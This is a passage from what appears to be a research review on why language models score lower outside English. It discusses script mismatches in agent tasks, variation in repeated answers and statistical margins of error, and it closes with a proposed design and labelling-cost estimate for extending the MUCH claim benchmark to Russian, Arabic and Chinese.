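Agents did worst in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, the three languages with non-Latin scripts. To find out why, Caciolai and colleagues had another model review attempts at 939 scenarios in these languages, again by Claude Opus 4.7. The reviewing model attributed 88 failures, about 9% of the scenarios, to script. It classed 53 of these as cases where the agent mishandled data that mixed scripts, and the other 35 as entirely the agent's fault.

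Typically, the agent searched for a name in Chinese characters when the data had it in Latin letters, and didn't try the other form. Sometimes its reasoning included both forms, but it still searched for only one. The team estimates that this lowered scores in these languages by about 2 points, roughly half of the gap between them and Latin-script languages such as Spanish and Indonesian.

The team found no errors in how the test converted names between scripts. But it had told the translation model to leave personal names unchanged, which may explain some of the mixed-script data. Real contact lists and calendars also mix scripts, so removing every inconsistency would make the test less realistic.

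### Variation between repeated answers

The gap also depends on how a test counts repeated attempts. For Claude Opus 4.7, it was 14.0 points on a single attempt, 9.1 when at least one of three attempts had to succeed, and 17.5 when all three did. The agent could often complete a task outside English, but less consistently than in English.

Piratla and colleagues found a similar pattern in factual recall. They asked five models questions from ECLeKTic and from a version of the MMLU exams that mixes languages within a question, repeating each question ten times. One question was when Kreeda Bharti, the subject of a Hindi article, was established. The correct answer is 1992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. If the model had learned nothing about Kreeda Bharti, its answers would probably have centred on another year.

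After combining the ten answers, the team estimated that responses in the source language agreed with those in the other languages on about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions and 95% of the mixed-language ones. They conclude that most of the gap comes from variation. But these percentages include questions that a model answers equally well in both languages, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.9% in the source language and 49.0% in the others. The 10% of questions where the responses disagreed could in principle account for most of that 10.9-point gap.

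The effect of reducing the variation is better evidence. On questions that ask for a year, combining ten answers left no statistically significant gap for three of four models. However, ECLeKTic has only about 70 such questions, so the test could have missed a gap of several points. In another experiment, adding five translations of the question to the prompt reduced the gap from 10.9 points to 3.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 6.0 to 3.4 for GPT-5 and from 13.4 to 8.5 for DeepSeek-R1. The translations may also have helped by giving the model other forms of a name.

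Names do seem to matter. Putting the original names into translated questions closed 60–70% of the gap for two Gemini 2.0 models, much more than the quarter that Bandarkar and colleagues' experiment implied. As in their experiment, some of the translated names may have been wrong. When Piratla and colleagues examined a few questions where the answers still differed between languages, they found translation errors, such as a Chinese version that called the "Rock Basement" festival "Rock Cellar".

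Variation in a model's answers to the same question can be the model's error as well as the test's. Suppose a model names Pepin as the first Carolingian king in 95% of attempts in English and 60% in Hindi, with various wrong names in the rest. A test that scores the most common of many answers shows no gap, because that answer is right in both languages. Such a test comes closer to measuring what the model can recall. But a Hindi speaker who asks once still has a 40% chance of a wrong answer, and scoring single answers measures what users like this experience.

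### What a single run can show

A score from a single run also depends partly on luck. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, its score will typically vary by about 3.5 points from run to run. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that one model's scores can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

Piratla and colleagues give standard deviations of about 2.5 points for accuracy in the source language and 0.8 for the other languages, which have many more questions. If the two accuracy estimates are independent, the gap between them has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap of 10.9 points is clearly larger than that, but GPT-5 mini's gap of 3.8 could be due to chance.

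Many published margins of error are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the usual standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. One reason is that many calculations treat several answers to the same question as independent evidence.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't solve the problem. In the Kreeda Bharti example, it made Gemini give the same wrong answer, 1986, every time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce variation and recommends collecting several answers per question.

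### A claim test in Russian, Arabic and Chinese

Dentan and colleagues suggested adding Russian, Arabic and Chinese to MUCH, their four-language claim test. An extended version would need more than translated questions to show whether a gap in accuracy between languages comes from the model or the test.

A test could have 200 questions per language, with 100 shared across all seven languages and 100 written by native speakers. The shared questions would measure the gap between languages, and the native speakers' questions would show whether it changes on local subjects. Mu-SHROOM already has questions in Arabic and Chinese, but none in Russian.

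Bilingual reviewers would check that each translation keeps the same answer, doesn't give it away, and comes with a list of accepted spellings. They should prioritize errors of meaning over awkward wording. In Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker's audit, 68% of the tasks with a mismatch between question and answer had a different result after correction, compared with 41% of those with awkward wording. Questions written natively in a language need checking too, since *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) found more faults in the natively written part of an Indian-language test than in the translated part.

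Each new language needs its own segmenter, and native speakers would check the claims in a sample of answers. The share of answers with at least one error doesn't depend on the segmenter, so it should appear beside the share of false claims.

In every language, two trained people would label the same number of claims, which avoids Mu-SHROOM's unequal groups of annotators. They wouldn't see each other's labels, the name of the model or any automatic verdict. A third person would settle disagreements. The instructions should specify when a name in Latin letters is acceptable in another script, because graders can apply this exception inconsistently. *XHotpotQA* (2026) reports that a model judge applied such an exception unevenly across languages, even though the rule was in its prompt.

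The labelled answers should be a random sample, without the filtering that made the MUCH benchmark easier. The four original languages would need new human labels too, because people checked only 200 of the answers that MUCH kept.

The human labels would then give a detector's precision and recall in each language, which researchers need to correct its error rates. Researchers should also report how many correct claims the detector wrongly flags. In MUCH, roughly 30% of claims are false, so 5,200 claims would include about 1,560 false ones. If the detector finds 70% of them, treating the claims as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 points on that 70%. But false claims cluster in the same answers and questions. *evalci* notes that accounting for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple a standard error, and tripling it here would widen the margin to about 7 points.

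### Same questions and repeated answers

Using the same questions in two languages makes the gap more precise, but mainly if the model answers each question several times. For n questions with k answers each in both languages, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[(D + W/k) / n].

W is the random variation in single answers, summed over the two languages. D is the variation between questions. If both languages use the same questions, D covers only how much the gap between the languages varies from question to question. If they use different questions, D includes all the differences in difficulty.

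Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. In English, the model has a 90% chance on the easy ones and 50% on the hard ones, while in Arabic it has 70% and 30%. The true gap is 20 points. With 200 questions per language, the 95% margins of error are:

| | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions in each language | ±9.4 points | ±4.8 points |
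| Same questions in both languages | ±8.5 points | ±2.7 points |

In real data the gap would vary between questions, so the smallest margin would be larger than 2.7. Researchers can estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their answers and claims, and recalculating the gap each time. They can also check the method by splitting one model's English answers into two groups and confirming that any gap between them is within the margin of error, as it should be.

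To find the causes of the remaining gap, reviewers would examine some of the shared questions that a model gets right in English but wrong in Arabic, and a random sample of those it gets right in both. They would correct faulty translations and grades in both groups, then ask the model the corrected questions again. If they checked only the questions it got wrong in Arabic, they would remove only the faults that lower the Arabic score.

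### What the labels would cost

MUCH has 20,751 claims, or about 5,200 per language. At the speed Dentan and colleagues measured, labelling that many claims twice would take

5,200 × 2 / 350 ≈ 30 hours per language.

That is about 90 hours for the three new languages, or 210 for all seven. At $40 an hour, for example, the 30 hours for each language would cost $1,200, although Dentan and colleagues wrote that human labelling would make adding languages "prohibitively expensive".

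The estimate leaves out writing, translating and reviewing the questions, building and checking the segmenters, recruiting and training the annotators, and running the models. It also leaves out the work of the third person, who would have 520 claims to settle in each language if the two annotators disagreed on 10% of them. The speed of 350 claims an hour comes from European languages and short claims. If Russian claims are longer, or evidence in Arabic is harder to find, the work could easily take twice as long.

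Collecting repeated answers would add far more claims to label. MUCH's answers averaged 5.3 claims before filtering, so 5,200 claims would cover only about 980 answers, or five per question. Ten answers from each of four models to 200 questions would make 8,000 answers and about 42,000 claims per language. Labelling every claim twice would take about 240 hours per language, so a detector would have to label most of them, with the human-labelled sample used to correct for its errors.
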